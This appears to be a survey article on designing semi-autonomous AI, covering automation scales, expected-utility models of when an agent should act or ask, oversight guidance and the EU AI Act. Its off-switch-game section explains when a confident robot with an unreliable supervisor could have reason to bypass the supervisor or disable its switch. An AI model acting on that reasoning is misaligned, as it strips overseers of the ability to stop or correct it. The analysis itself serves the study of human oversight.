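# Control, interaction and interface designs for AI systems that are deliberately not fully autonomous

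## What semi-autonomous AI is and where a person can hold control

Semi-autonomous AI systems do part of a job and leave the rest of the work, or some of the decisions, to a person. The person keeps those decisions by design, even where the system could make them. Examples include a program that drafts an email and waits for someone to press "send", and a coding assistant that asks before it deletes a file. The term was already in use in 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank wrote of "supervisory control of semiautonomous systems" in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In such systems, a person on the surface directs an underwater machine that can manage short stretches of work by itself.

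Most current discussion concerns *agents*, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code, sending email or browsing the web. Definitions vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as any software that contains an AI model and acts within some environment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also requires the software to be able to make plans that fit the context, in surroundings it cannot fully predict.

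Most agents are built around a language model, which can only produce text. To act, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model then runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Each such request is a *tool call*, and a long task is a loop of them. Because the software receives every request before running the tool, a designer can make it wait for a person, check the request against a rule, or let the request through.

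Feng and colleagues define *autonomy* as the extent to which a designer lets an agent operate without the user's involvement. Other definitions treat it as an ability, including the one that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which is an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. The difference matters because *capability*, how much a system can do, can increase while the designer keeps its autonomy fixed. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a weak one may run unattended for months on a simple chore. Feng and colleagues also distinguish a third quantity, agency, which in practice is the reach of the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has low agency and high autonomy.

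*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes approval, which designers can choose to require, from reversibility, which depends on the action itself. Requiring a person to approve the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, for example, does not make the ticket refundable.

### Buying museum tickets

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday. There are five points at which that person can hold control.

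The person can set limits beforehand, such as spending at most $60, using only the museum's own site, and never giving out a passport number. A permission set in advance for a whole class of actions (allow, ask or never) is a *standing rule*. Next, the agent can present its plan, such as looking for late-morning slots, buying two adult tickets and adding the visit to a calendar. In *plan review*, the person reads, edits and accepts the plan before the agent acts on it, and might mention that one visitor is a student. While the agent works, the person can watch the browser, type a correction, or assume direct control (a *takeover*). When the agent reaches the payment button, it can stop and show a *permission prompt*, a request to approve that one action, with the date, price and refund terms on the screen. Afterwards, the person can check the confirmation against the *action record*, the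 agent's list of steps, reasons and screenshots, and cancel the booking if the museum allows it.

These points differ in what they can catch and when. Suppose the checkout page offers a $15 audio guide and the agent accepts it. This is *overreach*, an action beyond what the person asked for. The $60 limit may not stop the purchase, and the plan couldn't have mentioned it because the offer appeared only at checkout. A permission prompt would reveal it if the prompt itemises the total and the person reads it. The action record would also show it, but only after the agent has paid.

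### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is now best known for a ten-level scale that runs from no computer help to no human input. In the ticket example, the person buys the tickets unaided at level 1. At level 2 the computer lists every available slot, at level 3 it lists a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it buys the recommended slot if the person approves. At level 6 it buys unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it buys and then always reports, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it chooses and buys the tickets and ignores any input from the person.

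If the person doesn't respond, the system buys the tickets at level 6 but not at level 5. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out, and the person can't stop the purchase at any of them.

A single number only crudely describes a system that does several different things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The ticket agent might collect opening times and prices without help, rank the slots by a rule the person can adjust, offer three of them, and pay only after the person approves. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging such a mix mainly by its effects on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.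 They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can give the operator new coordination work.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe five roles a user can have, ordered from the least autonomous agent to the most. The model and its tools stay the same across all five, to show that only the design changes. The ticket agent could be designed for any of these roles.

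| The person's role | What the ticket agent does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises refund rules while the person browses | Plans the whole purchase, chooses the slot and pays |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and compares slots while the person checks which time suits a friend | Edits the plan, keeps some steps, takes over at any moment |
| Consultant | Leads the search and asks whether price or time of day matters more | Answers, comments, pauses the work and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
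| Approver | Picks a slot, fills in the form and stops at payment | Allows or refuses, supplies a password, names in advance the actions that need approval |
| Observer | Buys the tickets and finds a way round any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

An operator's agent may still offer help without being asked. This is called a *proactive suggestion*, and at this level it has no effect until the person accepts it. Consultants and approvers are harder to tell apart. The agent asks a consultant open questions, such as "what matters to you?", while an approver says yes or no to a choice the agent has already made. The names can also mislead, because *Defining AI Agents* includes another scale that labels the AI's role instead of the person's. On that scale, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it.

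Feng and colleagues raise two difficulties with the approver's role. People may stop reading and approve everything, and an agent may fail to identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) offers some evidence for the second. Its agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but in the researchers' judgement could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. If that is typical, a designer who wants the ticket agent to stop at payment would do better to build the stop into the surrounding software than to rely on the model's judgement.

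Others have adopted the five roles as a vocabulary. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter governance for the more autonomous ones. To measure an agent's level, Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and then gets more and more human help until it passes some threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle rather than how much it has, which doesn't fit well with their own definition. An agent that passes alone would rank as fully autonomous even if its designer had made it ask permission at every step.

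### Direct manipulation, delegation and Shneiderman's two dimensions

An older disagreement about whether people should hand tasks to software at all underlies all these scales. Shneiderman and Maes debated it before two conference audiences in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended *direct manipulation*, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to filter the films, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 were left. He argued that people who can see and predict what a system does will take responsibility for what they do with it.

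Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that this suited trained users and well-organized data. She argued that the web was disorganized and constantly changing, that most of its new users were untrained, and that people with too much to do have always delegated. Her group's Kasbah agents bought and sold second-hand goods within limits that users set beforehand. For example, a student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album within two months, ask $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out on price until near the end. Maes answered the objection that delegation means giving up control by saying that she gives up control of the details when a mechanic fixes her car, and doesn't mind as long as the job turns out well.

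Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debates suggested. Maes called the approaches complementary and said that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms below the surface if the interface stayed predictable. He also recalled a debate in which Maes cited his autofocus camera as a kind of agent while a colleague was using it to photograph the event. Nearly every picture came out blurred, because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame.

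Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about whether software can work out what a person wants. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) contains their written statements for the debate. Maes forecast agents that know users' interests, while Shneiderman doubted that intentions are "so easily determined". Language models have made vague wording less of a reason for that doubt, but people still often leave a preference out of the request altogether. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, then at Microsoft, responded to the debate by combining agents and direct manipulation in one system, with a model of when the software should act, ask or stay silent. An arrangement in which either the person or the software may start the next step is called *mixed initiative*.

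Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, later criticized the scales themselves. He argued that a single line from human control to automation makes designers think they must give up one to get the other, so he put the two on separate axes. A lift and a digital camera are high on both, because the machinery does nearly everything and the user still feels in charge. A mousetrap is low on both. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, because there is no time to ask anyone. Piano playing combines low automation with high human control, because people want to do the playing themselves.

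Excessive automation and excessive human control are both dangerous. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on one sensor, was not mentioned in the user manual, and could override pilots who had not been trained to switch it off. Excessive human control also causes deaths, so he approves of ignition locks that test a driver's breath and systems that keep train drivers from speeding through curves.

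It is less clear that the trade-off disappears. A lift passenger controls the destination and the machinery controls the motor, so each fully controls a different thing. But for any single decision, such as whether to pay for these tickets now, either the person or the agent makes the final choice. Shneiderman's argument works best when combined with the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. The agent then does most of the searching and shows all the slots on one clear screen, but leaves the choice and the payment to the person. Shneiderman would still object to calling that person a collaborator, because he insists that computers are not teammates.

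### Why a designer might stop short of full autonomy

The ticket buyer said "Saturday" but did not say that they would rather go on Sunday than pay double, perhaps because the question had never come up. An agent can guess at such preferences or ask about them, and a wrong guess matters most when nobody can reverse the result. A check afterwards may be enough for a free booking that the person can cancel, but a non-refundable booking calls for a check before payment.

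Accountability is another reason. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator's role for high-stakes expert work, partly because it can be unclear who answers for an error when no human is involved. Keeping a person in the process isn't enough, since someone who approves without looking takes on the blame without adding protection. Skill is also a reason, because a language learner who lets an agent write every translation won't learn the language. Maes rejected the complaint that agents make users "dumb", saying she would never learn to fix cars and preferred to learn other things. Her answer holds as long as expert help is always available, which is a lot to assume when the user is also the agent's backup.

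Mitchell and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, make the most sweeping case for restraint. They collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, identified fourteen values in them, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. They found several risks: errors compound over many steps, actions that are harmless on their own can combine to cause harm, and an agent with a person's own logins can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm. They conclude that risk grows as people cede control, that full autonomy has no clear benefit, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and only human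 cross-checking exposed the mistake.

This argument is about what could go wrong and doesn't measure how often it does. Their analysis also finds that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, can grow with autonomy. Much of the argument depends on what "fully autonomous" means. In their table of agent levels, it describes a model that creates and runs new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely, though their text adds "beyond predefined constraints". On Feng and colleagues' scale, it means that the user has no control except an off-switch. A coding agent that writes its own programs but asks before running each one is at the top of the table's scale and near the bottom of Feng and colleagues'. These different definitions may explain why *Defining AI Agents* could still state in September 2026 that no fully autonomous agents were in operation.

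Leaving an AI's capability unused also has drawbacks. Every question takes a person's attention, and the Saturday slot may sell out while a permission prompt waits for an answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a person's intervention can make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them to follow, and that full autonomy may be justified in a sealed test environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues note the broader argument that highly autonomous AI might offset human error, help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains, but they respond that people should keep some control even then.

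The value of leaving a decision to a person depends on that person's state of mind. *Overreliance* is accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's recommendations over other evidence, including one's own observations. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It tends to fade when a person only watches the system, which is one of the problems Bainbridge (1983) called ironies of automation.

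Several kinds of evidence bear on these designs. Mathematical models calculate when a question is worth the interruption, given assumptions about the downsides of asking and of not asking. Experiments can isolate the effect of one design, though usually on short tasks where participants have little at stake. Usage records from deployed products cover real work but seldom reveal why people clicked as they did, and because those people chose their own settings, the effect of a setting is hard to isolate. Interviews can provide those reasons, as far as people know them. An incident report proves that a failure can happen but gives almost no indication of how often it does.

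## Deciding when a system should act, ask or stay silent: models, guidance and law

When a checkout page offers a $15 audio guide, the ticket agent can add it, ask the buyer, or leave it out. Adding it helps if the buyer wants it but otherwise wastes $15. Asking prevents the waste but interrupts the buyer, and leaving it out may deprive them of something they would have liked. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz compared such options by their *expected utility*, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

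### Two thresholds

The system estimates p, the probability that the user wants the action, from evidence such as the wording of an email. The designer assigns a value to acting and to not acting, both for when the user wants the action and for when they don't. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, acting brings a benefit b when the user wants the action and does harm c when they don't. Acting is then better on average when pb > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(b + c). This threshold is 0.5 if the harm equals the benefit and 0.8 if the harm is four times the benefit.

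Asking adds two more outcomes, one for each answer. Asking about an unwanted action usually does less harm than taking it, while asking about a wanted action is usually a little worse than going ahead. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against p, and the line for asking can be the highest of the three in the middle of the range. The system then has two thresholds. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at the lower one, and acting becomes better than asking at the upper one. If asking lowers utility enough, it is never the best option, and the system again has a single threshold between doing nothing and acting.

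The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the system should be surer before it acts. A large screen lowers the threshold because an unneeded window hides less of the user's work. The threshold is also lower for someone in a hurry, who loses more when the system fails to help.

### LookOut

Horvitz's team built this reasoning into LookOut, an assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. The team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

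Users still had to check and save the appointment. If LookOut guessed wrong, they had to do little more than close a window, so its threshold for acting could be lower than it would need to be for sending invitations to five colleagues. LookOut could also offer less when it was unsure. If a message proposed meeting "later in the week" without giving a definite time, LookOut could show that week in the calendar and leave the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly, which gives designers a fourth option, between asking and acting.

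In one of its modes, LookOut asked its questions aloud through an animated character. If the user didn't answer, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut also delayed its offers to give people time to read. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz measured how long several users read messages before scheduling anything, but did not compare people using LookOut with people working without it. LookOut is good evidence that a working program can apply the model, but without that comparison there is no evidence that it helped its users.

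### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A wanted action earns 10 points, an unwanted one loses 40, and doing nothing earns 0. Asking subtracts 2 points whatever the answer. To begin with, the person is a perfect reviewer, who approves every wanted action and refuses every unwanted one.

| Option | Expected value in points |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Act | 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40 |
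| Ask | 10p − 2 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 2 > 0, which means p > 0.20. It is better than acting when 10p − 2 > 50p − 40, which simplifies to p < 0.95. The system should therefore stay silent below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.95, and act above 0.95. If it had no way to ask, it would act above 0.80, where 50p − 40 becomes positive.

Asking is best over such a wide range because the penalty for a question is so small compared with the 40-point penalty for a mistake. At p = 0.90, for instance, acting is worth 5 points and asking 7. The range narrows as the penalty for asking rises, and disappears when it reaches 8 points.

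Real reviewers miss things. Suppose that the person still approves every wanted action but stops only a share r of the unwanted ones. This share is the reviewer's *catch rate*. An unwanted action now gets through with probability 1 − r, so asking is worth

10p − 40(1 − r)(1 − p) − 2.

Acting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), and asking is worth 40r(1 − p) − 2 more than that. Asking is therefore better than acting when p < 1 − 1/(20r). It is better than doing nothing when its value is above zero, or when p > (42 − 40r)/(50 − 40r).

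| Catch rate r | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 and 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 and 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 and 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 and 0.90 |
| 0.25 | No range (both limits are 0.80) |

As the reviewer gets worse, the lower limit rises steeply while the upper limit hardly moves. An inattentive reviewer mainly makes asking less useful for doubtful actions, where it might seem most prudent. At p = 0.50 and r = 0.50, asking is worth 5 − 10 − 2 = −7 points, so the system would do better to stay silent.

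Asking has its greatest advantage at p = 0.80, where acting and doing nothing are both worth 0. Below 0.80, the better alternative is doing nothing, and asking gains value as p rises. Above 0.80, the better alternative is acting, and asking has fewer mistakes to catch as p rises. At p = 0.80, asking is worth 8 − 8(1 − r) − 2 = 8r − 2, which is positive only if the catch rate r exceeds 0.25. If it doesn't, the system should act when p > 0.80 and otherwise do nothing. In general, asking is worthwhile only if r > k/b + k/c, where k is the penalty for asking.

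Whether a permission prompt makes a system safer also depends on what the agent would have done without it. If the agent would have acted without asking, even a mediocre reviewer helps, provided that the mistakes they catch outweigh the interruptions. But a designer may let the agent attempt actions it would otherwise not have attempted because the prompt is there, and any harm the reviewer then misses would not have happened without the prompt.

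### The off-switch game

In Horvitz's model, the designer makes the system ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a person and a robot to study whether a system that could bypass its user would have any reason of its own to let the user decide. The robot's only goal is to maximise value for the person, but it is uncertain what the person values. It is considering an action whose value to the person, U, could be positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

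Suppose the person always chooses correctly. Waiting then preserves every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

- the probability that U is positive, multiplied by its average size when it is positive
- the probability that U is negative, multiplied by its average size when it is negative.

In the worked example, these are 10p and 40(1 − p). At p = 0.90 they are 9 and 4, so waiting is 4 points better than acting. Subtracting the 2-point penalty for a question leaves asking 2 points ahead, as before. The game is in effect Horvitz's problem with no penalty for asking. Under that condition, if the person is always right, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains whenever it assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

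This reason to defer depends on two conditions. The robot must be uncertain about the sign of U, because otherwise the person's decision adds nothing. The person's choice must also depend on what the action is worth to them. If they pressed the switch at random, the press would carry no information about U, and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

Human error weakens the second condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. To study less extreme cases, they assume a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices.

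When β is set to 10 in the worked example, the person approves 73% of wanted actions and 2% of unwanted ones. Even with no penalty for asking, waiting is then best only when p is between about 0.09 and 0.94. Above 0.94, the robot serves the person better by acting without asking, because they would refuse too many actions they want. The earlier reviewer made the opposite mistake of approving unwanted actions, which also reduces the value of asking.

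Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how sharply the person's approval rises with U) − |μ| × (the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's discernment. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. A confident robot with an erratic supervisor therefore has little reason to wait and may have reason to bypass the supervisor.

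A designer might respond by making the system less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated customers whose preferences the robot could observe only imperfectly. Extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss in value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too uncertain keeps waiting and is too inefficient to be useful.

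Deference also depends on who knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases in which the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. If the AI sees everything the person sees, it has no incentive to defer, even to someone perfectly rational. If a perfectly rational person sees everything, the AI can always defer to them. Giving the person more information can nevertheless make the AI defer less.

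In a variation on the ticket example, an agent books both museum visits and outdoor concerts, and its prompts show only the price. The person refuses overpriced tickets of either kind, so the agent has reason to ask about both. The person then gets a rain forecast and starts refusing everything on wet days, which is sensible for concerts but not for museums. The agent may now do better by booking museum visits without asking. Naming the event in the prompt would solve the problem, so what the agent asks can matter as much as whether it asks.

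The original game covers a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide. Designers also don't build today's language-model agents to calculate and maximise U. The game explains when deference would make sense for a system that serves a person, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular agent will do.

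### What the models need

These models require a probability, a measure of how bad each outcome would be, and a catch rate, but designers rarely have reliable figures for all three.

The probability must be *calibrated*, meaning that users want nine in ten of the actions to which the system assigns p = 0.90. If a system in the worked example estimates 0.96 when the true figure is 0.85, it acts and earns an average of 2.5 points, when asking a perfect reviewer would have earned 6.5. LookOut dealt with one recurring question and could learn from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. An agent that books travel, edits code and sends email faces many different questions, some of them only once. It can produce a percentage for each, but the designer has few past cases to check it against.

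The burden of a question and the harm from a mistake are hard to compare. How much a question disrupts users depends on what they are doing at that moment, and a mistake may harm someone else, such as the recipient of a badly judged email. In that case, the user's preferences give the wrong answer about when to ask. LookOut lets users set thresholds directly so that they don't have to do the calculation, but as Horvitz notes, any threshold still implies some view of how bad questions and mistakes are.

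The catch rate is the most awkward of the three because the design can change it. Each extra question may make the person less attentive to the next. A designer who measures a catch rate of 0.90 might let the agent ask whenever p is above 0.43. If the prompts then reduce the catch rate to 0.50, the threshold should have been 0.73. A person may also spot a wrong price far more often than a subtle flaw in a program, so one overall rate can mislead. Trials of permission prompts have measured catch rates directly, and a designer needs such figures for the particular kind of action.

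### Risk, reversibility and sensitivity

Practical guidance replaces the missing numbers with features of the action that a designer can recognise in advance. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, published in 2019 by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, including Horvitz, is an early example. Under one of its 18 guidelines, a system that is unsure of the user's goal should ask a clarifying question or offer a more limited service. Under others, users should be able to dismiss and correct the system easily. The guidelines keep much of Horvitz's reasoning without the equations, but they predate agents that can spend money or delete files during a long unattended task.

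The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses agents in a companion report. Its Principle 10, on human oversight, assumes that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions. It calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. A person can approve an action beforehand, monitor the agent as it works, review a batch of actions together, or have another AI system help with the checking.

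The companion report also cites a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that lists four triggers for human approval. These triggers correspond roughly to quantities in the expected-utility model.

| Criterion | What it approximates in the model |
|---|---|
| High stakes | A large cost if the action is unwanted |
| Irreversibility | A cost that nobody can reduce afterwards |
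| Sensitive data or accounts | A cost that is hard to price and may fall on other people |
| Unusual behaviour by the agent | A lower probability that the user wants the action |
| A boundary the user has set | A threshold chosen directly, without calculation |

Reversibility has an especially large effect. If the buyer can cancel a booking and a mistake loses only 4 points instead of 40, an agent with a perfect reviewer should ask when the probability that the buyer wants the booking is between 0.20 and 0.50, and act without asking above that. If the mistake is permanent and loses 400 points, the same agent should ask up to a probability of 0.995. But if the reviewer catches only half of unwanted actions, asking about the 400-point action is best only between about 0.96 and 0.99, and below 0.96 the agent should do nothing. A permission prompt alone is therefore weak protection for an irreversible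 action unless the reviewer is very good. A designer who doubts the reviewer can forbid the action with a standing rule or find a version that people can undo, such as a refundable ticket.

Principle 10 also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, so that they earn autonomy instead of receiving it by default. In the model's original example, the agent should stop asking once p is above 0.95. If the actions are alike and independent, about 59 wanted actions in a row would justify 95% confidence that p is that high. For the 400-point mistake, where the upper threshold is 0.995, the agent would need nearly 600. A good record on frequent, low-stakes actions is also weak evidence of reliability on rare, high-stakes ones. If the record consists of a person's approvals, careless approvals make the agent look more reliable than it is.

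### Correcting a system after it has started

Besides asking first, a system can limit the harm of a wrong guess by letting people change what it is doing. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) concentrates on this approach. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. This differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently.

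Herrmann illustrates the idea with a car that parks itself. The driver can pause the car while a group of preschoolers passes. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel for a while or tell the car to change direction earlier, for this manoeuvre only. The same options exist for separate decisions. When an AI system recommends replacing a factory pump because its pressure is fluctuating, the operator can reject the recommendation or raise the limit for acceptable fluctuation in this case. The operator can also deliberately ignore the warning, with a spare pump ready, to learn how reliable the warnings are.

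An interface that supports this must show the relevant parts of the process and the possible interventions, and let the person start, finish and sometimes undo those interventions quickly. Because the change expires by itself, nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on. Explanations also matter, because someone whose car is heading for the tree needs to know whether a camera is dirty or the software doesn't take such soil into account.

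In the expected-utility model, acting without asking is less dangerous when a person can intervene. If the person notices and corrects half of the unwanted actions before they do any harm, with negligible effort, the average loss from an unwanted action falls from 40 points to 20. The threshold between acting and doing nothing then falls from 0.80 to 0.67. But the person must notice the problem in time. Herrmann argues that people should not have to watch AI constantly or correct it routinely, and that a system needing that much attention should be replaced or reconfigured. That is reasonable for a car that parks itself while its driver stands beside it, but harder to arrange for an agent that makes a payment in a second. Herrmann supports the argument with examples such as the car and the pump, not with measurements of how often people intervene successfully.

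### Microsoft's draft code

Some guidance gives human control fixed priority instead of weighing it against other goals. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

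In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident or its supervisor becomes less reliable. Under a fixed ranking, by contrast, the model should accept shutdown even when it estimates that the person is mistaken. The rule doesn't depend on estimates of p or r, which may be wrong or manipulated by an attacker. However, the model will sometimes abandon useful work because of a bad human decision. The ranking also doesn't specify how often a model should ask during ordinary work, so a model can obey every order to stop and still interrupt its user far too often or too rarely.

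Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a kind of constitution for future models in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so the document is evidence of the company's intentions, not of how its models behave.

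### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It supplements the Act's other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises as including risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

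The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, matches the strength of oversight to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
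- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 doesn't require a permission prompt before each action, and it sets no threshold for when a system must ask. In the worked example, the first three abilities should raise the catch rate, while the last two let the person act on what they have noticed. But the Article sets no minimum catch rate. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the person in charge might still approve most of the system's mistakes. A regulator can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but someone would have to test oversight with people and known errors to find out whether it is effective.

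The requirement is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters. The gain is smaller if both misread the same blurry photograph.

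No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A ticket-buying agent probably belongs in neither annex, so its designer could still choose whether the agent stops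 before paying.

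## Studies of pilots, drivers and robot operators

Article 14 relies on a person who can notice a fault and step in. Designers of power stations, chemical plants and aircraft had long relied on such a person, and Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why that person may be unable to do this. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

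### Bainbridge's argument

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may perform like a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember what they use and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand and were relying on skills from that work, which their successors would never acquire.

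The operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Operators who controlled the process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone summoned by an alarm hasn't had time to do this, and is probably facing an unusual fault that requires more skill than normal running.

Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether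 they look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

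### Experiments with more and less automation

Bainbridge didn't estimate how large these effects were. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and supervising drones. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, or if it also took on later stages. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and averaged the rank correlations, which can range from −1 to +1.

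| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

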